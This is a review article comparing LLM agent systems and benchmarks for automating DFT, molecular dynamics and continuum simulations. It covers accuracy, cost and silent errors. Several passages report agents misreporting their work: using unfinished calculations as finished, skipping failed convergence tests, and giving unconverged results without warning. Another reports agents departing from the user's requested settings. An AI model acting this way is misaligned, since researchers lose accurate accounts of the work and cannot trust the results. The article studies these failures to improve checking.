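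To test the estimates, Hu and colleagues had experts run the convergence tests for 68 crystals, which took more than 500 processor-hours. The resulting benchmark, DFTBench, lists the fastest settings that keep each crystal's energy within 20, 10 or 1 meV per atom of the most accurate value. The table gives the share of crystals for which each base model met the target. The number in brackets is the computing time relative to the experts' settings, so 1 is ideal.

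| Base model | Within 20 meV | Within 10 meV | Within 1 meV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% (14.3) | 67.0% (9.0) | 47.1% (4.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% (3.8) | 53.9% (3.0) | 14.9% (1.2) |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% (1.9) | 38.2% (1.3) | 13.6% (0.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.3% (2.4) | 25.8% (1.9) | 21.6% (0.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% (1.6) | 5.6% (1.3) | 4.5% (0.6) |

GPT-5.2 is the most accurate, but for the loosest target its settings take on average fourteen times as long as necessary. Opus 4.5 picks settings that are fast but too coarse. For all five models, the relative computing time for the strictest target is roughly a third of that for the loosest. This would happen if the models chose much the same settings for every target while the experts' settings became about three times as demanding. In Hu and colleagues' case studies, letting GPT-5.2 revise its first proposal reduced the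 computing time by up to a factor of 4.1.

These models are about a year old or older, and newer ones may estimate better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also the base model of DREAMS, met the 1 meV target for about a fifth of the crystals when it had to estimate. In DREAMS, it could run convergence tests on platinum, and its answer came within 1 meV of the human expert's. Platinum is only one well-studied system, and the quantity was different, but the result suggests that the extra runs are worthwhile when the answer depends on a few meV.

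Fine settings can't correct for physics that a calculation leaves out. Thirty-nine of the crystals need something beyond plain DFT, such as separate treatment of the two electron spins, a +U correction, or a correction for the weak van der Waals attraction between layers. The best model, Opus 4.5, met these requirements only 54 percent of the time. On magnetic materials, every model met the accuracy target in fewer than 6 percent of cases.

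Hu and colleagues also report that for most models the total energies from finished runs were within about 0.1 percent of the experts' values. An error of that size can still be too large. The total energy of silicon is on the order of 100 eV per atom, so 0.1 percent would be around 100 meV, five times the loosest target. TritonDFT more clearly saves human effort. It can set up 10 to 100 requests an hour, not counting the DFT runs, while the researchers Hu and colleagues surveyed managed fewer than one. The language model costs between 1 and 44 cents per request.

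### A plan without numbers

VASPilot (2025), an earlier team of agents for the DFT program VASP, prepares structures, runs jobs, recovers from errors and extracts results. According to Yang and colleagues, it takes its parameters from a software library's defaults and keeps the same sequence of steps throughout a run. Its tests covered semiconductors, for which defaults often work well, but defaults work less well when a material is found to be magnetic partway through a run.

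AutoDFT, which Yang and colleagues also built on VASP, divides the planning between two agents. The strategic planner receives the crystal structure and the request and writes a skeletal plan. Each step has an aim, a list of the earlier steps it depends on and a criterion for success, but no cutoff or k-point grid. The planner's prompt specifies three to six steps and gives rough relative run times, such as 30 to 100 times as long for a hybrid functional as for PBE. Just before each step runs, a second agent, the step planner, chooses the numerical settings using the energies, forces, changes of symmetry and warnings from all the earlier steps.

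In Yang and colleagues' nickel example, the user wants the density of states (the number of electron states at each energy) of a five-layer slab, for each layer and spin direction. The first steps must include magnetism and keep the cell size fixed, because resizing the cell would squeeze the vacuum. The final calculation starts from an electron density saved by an earlier run. VASP can read that file only if the cutoff and precision match, so the step planner's prompt includes a warning to copy both settings. A peak near the Fermi energy shifts when the k-point grid becomes denser, so AutoDFT refines the grid before computing the final result.

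A good fixed plan could handle some of this, since nickel's magnetism is textbook knowledge and an expert would know to preserve the vacuum. But nobody can tell in advance how dense a grid they will need to resolve the peak.

### Watching, repairing and reconsidering

AutoDFT checks a running job every ten minutes and raises an alarm if the energy oscillates without settling, if the force on an atom exceeds 100 eV/Å, or if the log contains one of sixteen known kinds of error. A language model then reads the end of the log and decides whether the job should continue. The design also calls for a language model to look at the log after every fifth check, but in the benchmark runs this happened less than once per task on average.

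If the job has to stop, the recovery agent receives the log, the settings and a history of earlier attempts, and proposes new settings. Its prompt includes expert advice. For example, if the total energy is positive, the agent should first check whether the material is a metal, because a smearing method designed for metals can give absurd energies for an insulator. It should then look for atoms less than 1.5 Å apart, which the prompt describes as unphysical, and only then change the convergence settings. The distance rule is too crude, since the atoms in carbon monoxide are 1.13 Å apart. The agent may also change the k-point grid, which is harmless for a single material but not in a comparison.

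AutoDFT allows three retries per step. The convergence agent in DREAMS repairs failed runs in much the same way, but AutoDFT also reconsiders runs that succeed. Its step reflector agent judges whether each result makes physical sense. The reflector can change the plan only three times, by inserting, dropping or replacing a step. If it asks for another change after that, the software accepts the result and moves on. This prevents endless loops, but a result the reflector found doubtful can end up in the final answer.

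The reflector helped AutoDFT correct a wrong result for nickel oxide, an insulator with a measured band gap of 4.0 eV. The first relaxation converged without any error but gave a gap of zero, as if the material were a metal. A fixed plan would have reported that value. The reflector triggered a rerun of the step, and over several rounds AutoDFT changed the size of the +U correction, forced the total magnetisation to zero and added a step to stabilise the insulating state. The final workflow had seven steps and gave a gap consistent with other DFT+U results.

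However, nickel oxide is a famous case, so the reflector already had an expected result to compare against. The +U correction directly affects the band gap, so an agent that keeps adjusting it until the result looks right will tend to reproduce the result it expected. For a material nobody has studied, the same behaviour could lead the agent to replace a correct but unexpected result with a wrong one that matches its expectation.

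### Results on VASPBench

Yang and colleagues tested AutoDFT on VASPBench, a set of 34 tasks they took from VASP's official documentation. The tasks cover nine types of calculation, from a single energy to crystal vibrations and X-ray absorption. A task counts as a success if the calculation converges and its output passes the benchmark's checks. For comparison, they ran a version in which the language model writes the whole plan at the start and ordinary code does the rest.

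| Base model | Successes, fixed plan | Successes, AutoDFT | GPU-hours per task, fixed plan | GPU-hours per task, AutoDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 32 | 22.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 29 | 37.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 31 | 40.3 | 22.6 |

AutoDFT's success rate is between 85.3 and 94.1 percent. Hand-written templates with no language model solved 23 tasks. With Claude and Gemini, AutoDFT used far less computing time than the fixed plan, partly because it stops hopeless jobs early. With GPT-5.2, it used twice as much. GPT-5.2 set parameters about ten times per task and the other two models three or four times, so GPT-5.2 seems to have redone a lot of work. The language model adds less than two dollars per task. At Yang and colleagues' price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the DFT runs cost between 29 and 88 dollars.

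The results in the table differ by only three to five tasks and come from single runs, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test three times with Gemini. The fixed plan succeeded in 75.5 percent of tasks on average. Having the language model choose all the parameters in advance raised this only to 76.5 percent. Allowing it to repair failed runs as well raised the rate to 81.4 percent, and the full system reached 91.2 percent, with 31 successes every time. About a third of the improvement over choosing everything in advance therefore comes from repair, and the rest from some combination of setting parameters late, monitoring and reflection. In a single run without the reflector, successes fell from 31 to 28.

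A better base model doesn't seem to remove the need for feedback. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the fixed plan solved 28 tasks and AutoDFT 31, though again in one run each. All these scores may be somewhat inflated, since the documentation is public and the models could have seen it in training.

VASPBench mainly tests whether a calculation finishes properly. To check accuracy, Yang and colleagues compared AutoDFT's results for 20 materials with PBE values from the Materials Project, a large public database of DFT calculations. Depending on the base model, the average error was 0.26 to 0.80 eV for the band gap, 0.17 to 0.51 Bohr magnetons for the magnetic moment, and 0.29 to 0.41 eV per atom for the formation energy (the energy change when pure elements combine into the compound). GPT-5.2 solved the most VASPBench tasks but had the largest band-gap error, even on the 16 materials that all three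 models completed.

Yang and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, which seems generous for the formation energies. The error of 0.29 eV per atom is nearly fifteen times the loosest target in DFTBench. PBE's own inaccuracy can't explain it, since the reference values have the same flaw. Some of the gap may come from legitimate differences, such as a +U correction in only one set of calculations, or different energies for the pure elements. Yang and colleagues did not establish the causes, and until someone does, these numbers are not a reliable guide to whether a new compound is stable.

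### The arithmetic of long chains

Small failure rates matter because a study has many steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

P = pⁿ

If a study has 26 steps and each is 99 percent reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.77, so nearly one study in four contains at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require each step to be 99.8 percent reliable.

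Repair is an easier way to get there. If software detects every failure and the agent retries once, with the same 99 percent chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts do, or once in 10,000 times. All 26 steps then succeed 99.7 percent of the time. If software detects only half of the failures, that figure drops to 88 percent. More retries would hardly raise it, because the agent doesn't retry steps that appear to have worked. Past a certain point, improving error detection therefore helps more than improving repair.

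Real steps aren't independent, so retries can help less or more than the formula implies. An agent that misunderstands a material's magnetism will probably misunderstand it again on the second attempt. But MASTER's structure builder did much better on its second attempt than on its first, because it had been told what was wrong. Its final success rate for structures with carbon monoxide was 96.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of building the structures for all 28 metals correctly would be 39 percent. A screening study can often tolerate one bad structure out of 28, unless the error makes that metal look like the best candidate.

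### Thousands of structures at once

A language model that makes every decision becomes a bottleneck when a study covers thousands of materials. *El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's role by running standard studies through an execution graph, a network of ordinary Python functions that do all the numerical work and pass results to one another. For example, one function relaxes a structure and another computes its stiffness. The graph is typed, meaning each input and output has a declared format that software can check. One language model translates the user's request into this format, and another chooses which properties to compute for each relaxed structure.

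The graph can relax many candidates and the known compounds they compete with in parallel, and can compute several properties of each relaxed structure at once. Each result moves on as soon as the next function can use it, waiting only where a later step needs the full set, such as the test of whether a candidate is stable against its competitors. If a structure fails, the graph records the failure and continues with the others.

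Potente relies mainly on machine-learned potentials, which is largely why it can handle so many structures. Ko and colleagues used it to compute the stiffness and heat capacity of 500 crystals, five times each, and the results closely matched those of a hand-written script. Calculations for one crystal, a compound of ytterbium, zinc and phosphorus, sometimes failed with both methods. For less standard jobs, a coding agent writes a new program using the same functions. Potente tested three potentials on 1,000 crystals this way, and all 3,000 calculations finished. On a gas-adsorption task, the language model cost 15 cents per run, about a quarter of the cost of using a general coding agent.

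The potentials can still be wrong. Ko and colleagues had Potente study a reaction on an iron surface with two potentials, using the same starting and final structures. In published DFT results, the reaction energy is +0.85 eV. Both runs finished normally, but one potential gave +0.53 eV and the other gave −2.28 eV, which would mean the reaction releases a lot of energy rather than absorbing it.

The agents in Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) also do molecular dynamics, but with older, simpler force formulas (classical force fields). *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. One agent builds the crystal, another finds a suitable force field, searching the web if necessary, and a third writes the input for the simulation program LAMMPS.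 A reviewer agent reads the logs and helps correct the input until the simulation runs without errors. To estimate a melting point, the agents hold half of a crystal still and melt the other half, then inspect a picture to check that the result is half liquid. If it isn't, they repeat the run at a higher temperature or for longer.

The results agreed well with those of human experts on tasks from lattice spacings to melting points. However, the experts used the structures and force fields that the agents had chosen. Vriza and colleagues note that the force field affects the results more than anything else, so the comparison tests how well the agents run a simulation but not their most important choice, the force field. *ChatAtom* (2026), which ran on an Argonne cluster, goes further. It turned one request into simulations of cracks in copper and aluminium, and in a separate campaign it generated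 and tested its own hypotheses.

The best source for measured speeds is *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues, 2026), which describes another Argonne system, on the Aurora supercomputer. The system was used to search metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic molecules, for materials that can harvest water from air. A planner agent divides the work among executor agents, which pass it to Parsl, an ordinary program for running many jobs in parallel. Each framework needs two simulations, one at high humidity and one at low, and these too use classical force fields.

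The largest full-length run covered 2,304 frameworks on 256 nodes of the supercomputer. Such runs took 5,500 to 8,000 seconds, or about two hours. A single simulation takes 1,600 to 4,400 seconds, so running all 4,608 one after another would have taken 85 to 235 days. The agents added only 60 to 90 seconds. Nearly all of the speed comes from the supercomputer and Parsl. A hand-written script could have used both just as well, so the benefit of the agents is that nobody has to write one.

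Language-model agents also add a new way for runs to fail. Four of Pham and colleagues' 25 runs stopped because the language model, gpt-oss-120b, put an invalid argument into a tool call, and each had to be restarted from the original request.

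## How agents divide the work, and whether several beat one

The Argonne system divides its work between a planner and a set of executors, and most of the other systems described so far also use several agents. Each extra agent needs its own instructions and adds messages that can go wrong. A team is therefore worth having only if it outperforms a single agent with the same tools.

### Why one long conversation causes trouble

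A language model keeps no memory between calls. Every time the scaffold calls the model, it sends the conversation so far, including all the earlier tool results. Suppose each call adds c tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The n-th call then has to process nc tokens, and the total over n calls is

total = c × n(n + 1)/2

If each call adds 2,000 tokens and processes the whole conversation again, one conversation of 100 calls processes 10.1 million tokens. Ten agents making ten calls each in separate conversations would process 1.1 million, plus the tokens in their instructions and messages to each other.

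Long histories also make agents less reliable. While developing DREAMS, Wang and colleagues saw agents lose the history of the task, disregard convergence results and check less as a run went on. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues repeatedly saw another fault in single agents, which would read one relevant page of the software manual, treat that as enough and go ahead.

An agent with a single job sees mostly text relevant to that job, and it can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. But other agents never see what it leaves out of its report unless they can look it up elsewhere.

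### The supervisor and the canvas in DREAMS

In DREAMS, only the supervisor can insert, modify or delete steps in the plan, and ordinary software rejects any edit that assigns a step to an agent that lacks the necessary tool. The supervisor hands out one step at a time, along with the overall objective and summaries of the earlier steps. When the worker finishes, the software checks that it called the required tool, so a worker can't just claim that it ran a test. The workers take turns, so the team saves no time by working in parallel, although the cluster can run many DFT jobs at once.

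The workers' tools are deliberately narrow. For a convergence test, the DFT agent writes one complete input file, and a batch tool makes copies in which only the tested setting differs. If the model wrote every file itself, it could easily change a second setting by accident. But narrow tools also limit the range of problems the agents can handle. The tools can build bulk crystals, ideal slabs and molecules at standard adsorption sites, but they don't systematically support steps or defects on a surface.

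The agent that diagnoses failed runs is built into a tool. It reads the job's input, output and error files and returns a short list of changes, so the long logs never enter the DFT agent's history. Wang and colleagues saw fewer erratic repairs this way than when the DFT agent read the logs itself, but they did not measure the difference systematically.

The agents share information through the canvas, a store that lasts for the whole study and that the user can inspect at any time. It holds three kinds of entry:

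- Notes are working documents. Editing one creates a new version and leaves the old one in place.
- Artifacts are the outputs of tools, each with its own identifier.
- Reports hold the findings of a completed phase. Once a report has passed its check, no agent can alter it.

An agent lists the entries on the canvas and then reads the one it needs. Entries stay in their original format, so no model has to copy out the coordinates of an atomic structure. After a report passes, the software archives the steps behind it and adds one summary to the supervisor's history.

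This keeps the prompts short. In one run of the platinum study, without the system's main checks, DREAMS made 207 calls to the language model, with an average input of about 8,200 tokens. Reading and writing the canvas, the agents' shared memory, used half of the input tokens.

### The 58 agents of El Agente Quntur

El Agente Quntur runs ORCA, a quantum-chemistry program. Its top agent, the "computational chemist", plans the study and interprets the results. The agents below it build molecules, set up and run the calculations, read PDFs and handle files. They pass results and failures upward, and the top agent can then revise the plan or reassign the work.

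Most of Quntur's 58 agents help write ORCA's input files. An orchestrator works out which parts of ORCA a calculation involves and which specialists to consult. Each specialist covers one area, such as solvents or excited states, and searches the relevant parts of the manual and the literature. Single agents usually left the processor and memory settings unchanged, whatever the size of the molecule. Quntur's orchestrator instead notes that the input may need a section on parallel processing, and a specialist then decides how many processors suit the molecule and the cluster.

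ORCA's output can run to more than 10,000 lines, too long for most models to read at once. Quntur has a tool that lists the sections of an output file with their line numbers, so an agent can read only the lines it needs. A single agent could use this tool just as well.

Each specialist agent has its own instructions and tools, but in the benchmark described below they all ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Specialisation therefore can't supply an ability that the base model lacks. Quntur has agents for molecular geometry, yet it could not prepare the starting and final structures for two studies of reactions at metal atoms, so Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues had to provide them. The method requires both structures to have their atoms in the same order and, apart from the reacting atoms, in nearly the same places.

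### Quntur against Claude Code

Using the same base model, Quntur averaged 90.5 points and Claude Code 61.7 over five attempts at each of the 17 tasks. Claude Code used 110.4 million tokens on average, compared with Quntur's 28.3 million, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its lower score. Raising Claude Code's reasoning effort in two of the five rounds didn't help.

Many of the points Claude Code lost came from definite errors. In all five runs on the fluorescence rate of formaldehyde, it kept the molecule flat, although formaldehyde bends out of its flat shape in the excited state. In four of five runs on magnetic resonance spectra, it left out one or both of the reference calculations needed to convert the computed values into the ones chemists report. It also sometimes used unfinished calculations in the final analysis as if they had worked. Quntur made mistakes too, but it more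 often noticed them and went back to fix them.

Still, the comparison favours Quntur in several ways. Its developers wrote the questions and marking schemes and graded the runs. They chose tasks to cover the main types of calculation in ORCA's documentation, and Quntur's specialists divide up much the same material. Claude Code could search the web and had basic instructions for preparing and running ORCA files, but it had no specialised chemistry instructions. Grading bias alone probably can't explain a 29-point gap, given how concrete the errors are. The developers have also published the files and their reasons for deducting points, so other chemists can check the grading.

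The scores reflect the workflow more than the accuracy of the answer, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that nine answers in ten are right. One task is to calculate the pKa of acetic acid, a measure of acid strength whose experimental value is 4.76. Quntur's five runs scored between 81 and 90 points, but their answers ranged from 8.48 to 13.02, and even the closest is wrong by a factor of about 5,000 in acid strength. High scores are not unreasonable here, because the task prescribes a model that treats water as a uniform medium, and such models often give poor pKa values.

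The larger problem is that Quntur and Claude Code differ in too many ways at once. Quntur has more agents, better instructions, a guided way of searching the manual and its own tools for reading output. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues say that a capable single agent might behave the same way with the right instructions, and that hierarchy may not always be necessary.

### MDCrow, ChemGraph and DREAMS

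Wang and colleagues compared DREAMS with two earlier systems. MDCrow is a single agent for molecular dynamics, and ChemGraph is a team of agents for computational chemistry. The researchers gave both systems the DFT tools from DREAMS but not its canvas, and ran all the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested DREAMS with and without its guard, a set of checks on every important value. They divided the platinum study into 26 essential steps, and each system attempted the study at least three times.

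| System | Steps attempted | Steps completed correctly | Error in final result | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 39% | 23% | no result | not reported |
| ChemGraph | 73% | 46% | 389% | 3.0 |
| DREAMS without guard | 100% | 81% | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| DREAMS with guard | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 23.9 |

MDCrow lost track of its context and misused tools. ChemGraph's agents repeated calculations and overwrote each other's files because they could not share information effectively. ChemGraph is also a team, so these results are better evidence for shared memory than for having several agents. Without its guard, DREAMS failed the tests of slab thickness and vacuum width. The calculations had not converged, but the agent picked a setting that seemed reasonable and continued. Its final number was nearly right, partly because the errors cancelled.

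The baselines were at a disadvantage here too. Wang and colleagues changed the baselines' prompts as little as possible, for example from "You are a molecular dynamics expert" to "You are a DFT expert". They also chose the task and the list of essential steps. The baselines used tools from DREAMS, where the tools can read and write the canvas directly, so the tools may have worked less well without the canvas. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several design features differ and that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. They did not test a version of DREAMS without the canvas, which would have been more informative.

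The systems also computed the spacing of atoms in lithium, a much shorter task. All four completed every step and got the same answer, 0.55 percent from the reference value, so the canvas and the supervisor did not improve accuracy here. ChemGraph used 0.27 million tokens, compared with 0.47 million for DREAMS without its guard and 0.50 million for MDCrow.

### A structured workflow that didn't help

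*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. In its benchmark, AutoMat, agents try to reproduce 85 claims from published studies. The researchers built an orchestrated agent for these tasks and compared it with Claude Code, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The orchestrated agent works in four phases. In the first, the language model can read the files but not change anything, and it writes a plan. In the second, it prepares the software and input files. In the third, an ordinary program runs the steps in order. If a step fails, a fresh session of the model reads the error and decides whether to retry the step, change the command, skip the step or stop. In the fourth, another fresh session compares the results with the claim.

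The two systems tied on 44.7 percent of the claims and split the rest fairly evenly. The orchestrated agent had more runs with execution failures (34 versus 25) but fewer with overconfident conclusions (9 versus 17). It also scored somewhat higher for scientific rigour, but that difference was not significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.076).

This comparison has fewer obvious biases than the previous two. Huang and colleagues built both the benchmark and the orchestrated agent, so any favouritism would probably have helped that agent, yet it didn't win. A separate language-model agent graded the runs, using expert instructions that the competing agents couldn't see. Experts also scored 40 runs, and the grading agent came within one point of their scores, on a five-point scale, 80 percent of the time. Such rough grading could hide a small benefit, but a difference as large as Quntur's would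 probably have shown up.

However, the orchestrated agent is very different from Quntur or DREAMS. It has no chemistry specialists, and Huang and colleagues say they did not intend its design to add scientific knowledge. It also writes its plan before it has run anything. Claude Code can try a command and adjust to the result, which Huang and colleagues think gave it an advantage in long tasks. In AutoDFT's tests, too, a plan that adapted to earlier results did better than a fixed one, which supports this explanation. AutoMat's result is therefore good evidence against a rigid sequence of phases, but weaker evidence against teams.

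### What the 1.5 percent refers to

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping claim against scaffolds. They analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. In their statistical model of success, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for only 1.5 percent.

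The study compared two scaffolds, both with a single agent. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. In the other, the model provider's software handles tool calls as structured data. The rest of the set-up was identical, so the 1.5 percent measures the effect of this choice of format. No run had a supervisor or shared memory, so the study can't show whether either would help.

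A factor's share of the variance also depends on which alternatives a study includes. If a factor has two equally common settings whose average scores differ by d, it contributes d²/4 to the variance. Two scaffolds that score 5 points apart contribute 6.25, while two base models 40 points apart contribute 400. Ríos-García and colleagues compared very unequal models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, but two very similar scaffolds. Quntur's benchmark has scaffolds that differ by 29 points but only one base model, so the model's share of the variance is zero by design.

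Tools are also a source of confusion because Ríos-García and colleagues count them as part of the task environment, whereas the Quntur and DREAMS papers present them as a central part of their systems. The 30.1 percent for task and scope doesn't measure how much tools help either, since every agent had the same tools for a given task.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix how agents reason. That conclusion goes well beyond what a comparison of two formats can show, but a second experiment is also relevant. They copied steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's history before it started. With one or two copied steps, agents beat their usual success rate in workflow tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties. In tasks such as working out the structure of an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the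 whole solution. Setting up a DFT calculation is more like the workflow tasks, so good context could matter more there than the 1.5 percent figure indicates.

### Replacing decisions with code

*El Agente Potente* tests a way of organising the work in which the language model makes fewer decisions. Ko and colleagues asked Potente to simulate how much carbon dioxide HKUST-1, a porous copper compound, takes up. They gave the same task to Claude Code with AtomisticSkills, a library of instructions and tools for atomistic simulation. Each system did the task five times.

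Potente made one tool call per run, which started its fixed graph of functions, and took about 6 minutes. Claude Code made 17 to 30 calls per run and took about 18 minutes. Potente's results ranged from 1.72 to 2.08 millimoles of gas per gram, while Claude Code's ranged from 0.54 to 2.16, a factor of four. Claude Code built a new workflow each time and relaxed the crystal structure first in only one run.

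Potente ran on GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1, while Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two systems also used different machine-learned potentials and sampling methods. These differences could explain the gap between the average results, and possibly some of the difference in spread. Neither system was accurate, as experiments give about 4.1 to 4.2 millimoles per gram, though Ko and colleagues asked for only a very short simulation. The comparison still shows that a fixed program can save a lot of model use on a standard job, but that saving has little to do with the number of agents.

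Token counts are a poor guide to cost. Claude Code used 33 times as many tokens as Potente but cost only about four times as much. The models have different prices, and providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes up much of a long conversation. Quntur's fourfold saving in tokens may therefore be a smaller saving in money.

### Memory, domain tools and independent checking

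The clearest evidence is for independent checking, because Wang and colleagues turned the guard on and off while keeping the agents, tools and canvas the same. With the guard, the share of essential steps that succeeded in the platinum study rose from 81 to 100 percent. Part of this gain is built in, since the guard blocks the workflow until each essential step has passed. Some may also come from a better model, because the guard's judges run on Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the agents' Sonnet 4.5. Runs with the guard used about 13 times as many input tokens.

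A second agent seems to help when it has information the first one lacks. The guard's judges can see where each value came from, and MASTER's structure reviewer has pictures and a form written by experts. MASTER's arbitrator had only two proposals from copies of the same model, and it did no better than a single agent.

The main evidence that domain tools and instructions help is Quntur's lead over Claude Code. A specialist's instructions could prevent many of Claude Code's errors, such as the missing reference calculations. Tools alone can't explain why some systems do better, because MDCrow and ChemGraph had nearly all the tools of DREAMS and still failed the platinum study. Their failure is also the best evidence that shared memory helps, because a lack of it is consistent with what went wrong in both systems, but nobody has tested its effect separately.

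None of these comparisons gives a single agent everything the team has. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues could run one that does by giving Claude Code the instructions of Quntur's specialists, as files it opens when needed, and the tool that indexes ORCA's output. Graders who don't know which system produced which run could then score both. If Claude Code matched Quntur's scores, most of Quntur's advantage would come from its chemistry instructions and tools, and developers could get that advantage without managing 58 agents.

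## Calculations that finish but are wrong

A simulation program stops with an error when it can't read its input or can't solve the equations the input describes, but it doesn't check whether the input matches what the user wanted. So a DFT program would probably have accepted the upside-down carbon monoxide that MASTER's structure builder once produced. A finished run is even weaker evidence of a correct calculation if an agent kept changing the input until the error message disappeared, because that process removes only the mistakes that produce error messages.

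### Benign, loud and silent errors

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' mistakes by how much damage they do and how easy they are to notice. A benign error departs from the instructions but leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously absurd result. A silent error lets the run finish with a plausible number that doesn't mean what it should.

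One example is the time step in molecular dynamics. If a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (fs, a millionth of a billionth of a second) and the agent sets 1 fs, the simulation needs twice as many steps but the result is still valid, so the error is benign. With 3 fs, the run finishes but its thermodynamic properties are wrong, which is a silent error. With 10 fs, the simulation crashes immediately, which does less harm than the silent error because nobody will use the result.

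Park and colleagues measured these errors in Paimon, their team of agents for atomistic simulation. In one test, an agent wrote 100 scripts to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte, and 99 contained the same silent error. The instructions said to remove any overall drift of the system, but the agent also switched on an option that subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions alone, which is part of what the script was supposed to measure. When a second model marked the relevant passages of the software manual, the pass rate rose from 1 to 66 percent. In a heat-conduction test, the most common mistake was leaving out an option that the heat-flow calculation requires. Marking the manual raised the pass rate from 42 to 72 percent, and a critic that reviewed each script raised it to 95 percent.

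Paimon then ran the whole electrolyte study 30 times, from the user's question to a diffusion rate. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud ones. A single agent with the same instructions and tools had 17 acceptable runs, 12 with silent errors and one with a loud error. Across both systems, the errors were silent in 16 of the 17 runs with serious errors. Park and colleagues caution that an improved single agent might do better. With only 30 runs, Paimon's true rate of silent errors could be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent.

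An error can be more or less serious depending on how the report is worded. In four of Paimon's runs, the agents reported a diffusion rate that had not quite converged. In three of the reports, they warned the user and recommended a longer simulation, so the researchers classed those errors as benign. The agents gave no warning in the fourth, so the researchers classed that error as silent.

### What a finished run rules out

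A finished run rules out unreadable input, missing files and equations that the solver can't handle. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how many other errors remain. They used MOOSE, a program for continuum simulation, which treats a material as a continuous medium and computes quantities such as temperature at every point. Unlike in DFT, the user of MOOSE chooses the equations. For a substance that spreads by diffusion, the equation might be

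∂c/∂t = D∇²c + s

where c is the concentration, D the diffusion coefficient and s a source that adds more of the substance. An agent that leaves out s still gets a smooth, believable solution.

Each object in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to an equation, so ordinary software can work out which equations a file contains and compare them with the intended ones. Song and colleagues did this for MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests with reference inputs written by experts. They scored each generated input on how well its equations, boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and time settings match the reference. In the table, a score below 0.85 counts as wrong physics, and all percentages are shares of the 220 requests.

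| Base model | Runs, after repair from error messages | Runs with wrong physics | Runs, after feedback on equations | Runs with wrong physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 91.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 40.0% | 86.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.1% | 39.1% | 87.7% | 27.7% |

After ordinary repair, about half of the inputs that ran had the wrong physics. Telling the model which terms were missing or unnecessary reduced this to about a third. During repair, the software compares each input with the model's own interpretation of the request, because there would be no expert reference in normal use. If that interpretation is wrong, the comparison cannot correct it, which may explain part of the remaining third.

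The test for whether an input runs is lenient. An input passes if the solver starts before the first error or if no error appears within two seconds, so some of these silent errors might have triggered an error message later in the run. But the score doesn't cover the mesh, the solver's convergence or any coefficients hidden in complicated material definitions, so some inputs counted as right may be wrong.

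### What convergence tests add

Convergence tests catch overly coarse settings that other checks can miss. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system of agents that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. In one test, the researchers made the initial time step a thousand times longer and switched off a stabilising step in the solver. The run finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from those of the original run by up to 8.57 percent. Repeating the run with a shorter time step would probably have revealed the problem.

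The size of the simulated system also needs a convergence test. In *AutoMOOSE*, Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026) had agents simulate copper as its small crystal grains merge into fewer, larger ones. The speed of this process depends on temperature through an activation energy, which the user had set to 0.230 eV, so analysing the results should recover that value. With 15 grains, the analysis gave 0.296 eV, 29 percent too high, although the data lay almost perfectly on the expected straight line (R² = 0.994). The cause was the small number of grains, and inputs written by humans gave 0.267 eV, also too high. When Manna and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of different sizes and extrapolated to large systems, they got 0.228 eV.

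Convergence tests can't reveal a missing source term, just as they can't reveal a wrong functional in DFT.

### Conservation laws and limiting cases

Checking conservation laws catches errors that create or destroy matter or energy, but it doesn't catch wrong inputs. In a sealed reservoir, the increase in stored carbon dioxide must equal the amount injected. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues asked for injection at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The agents instead set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop injection on schedule. If injection continued to the end, the reservoir received roughly 6 or 12 times the requested amount. The mass balance was still correct because the increase in stored gas matched the amount injected in the simulation.

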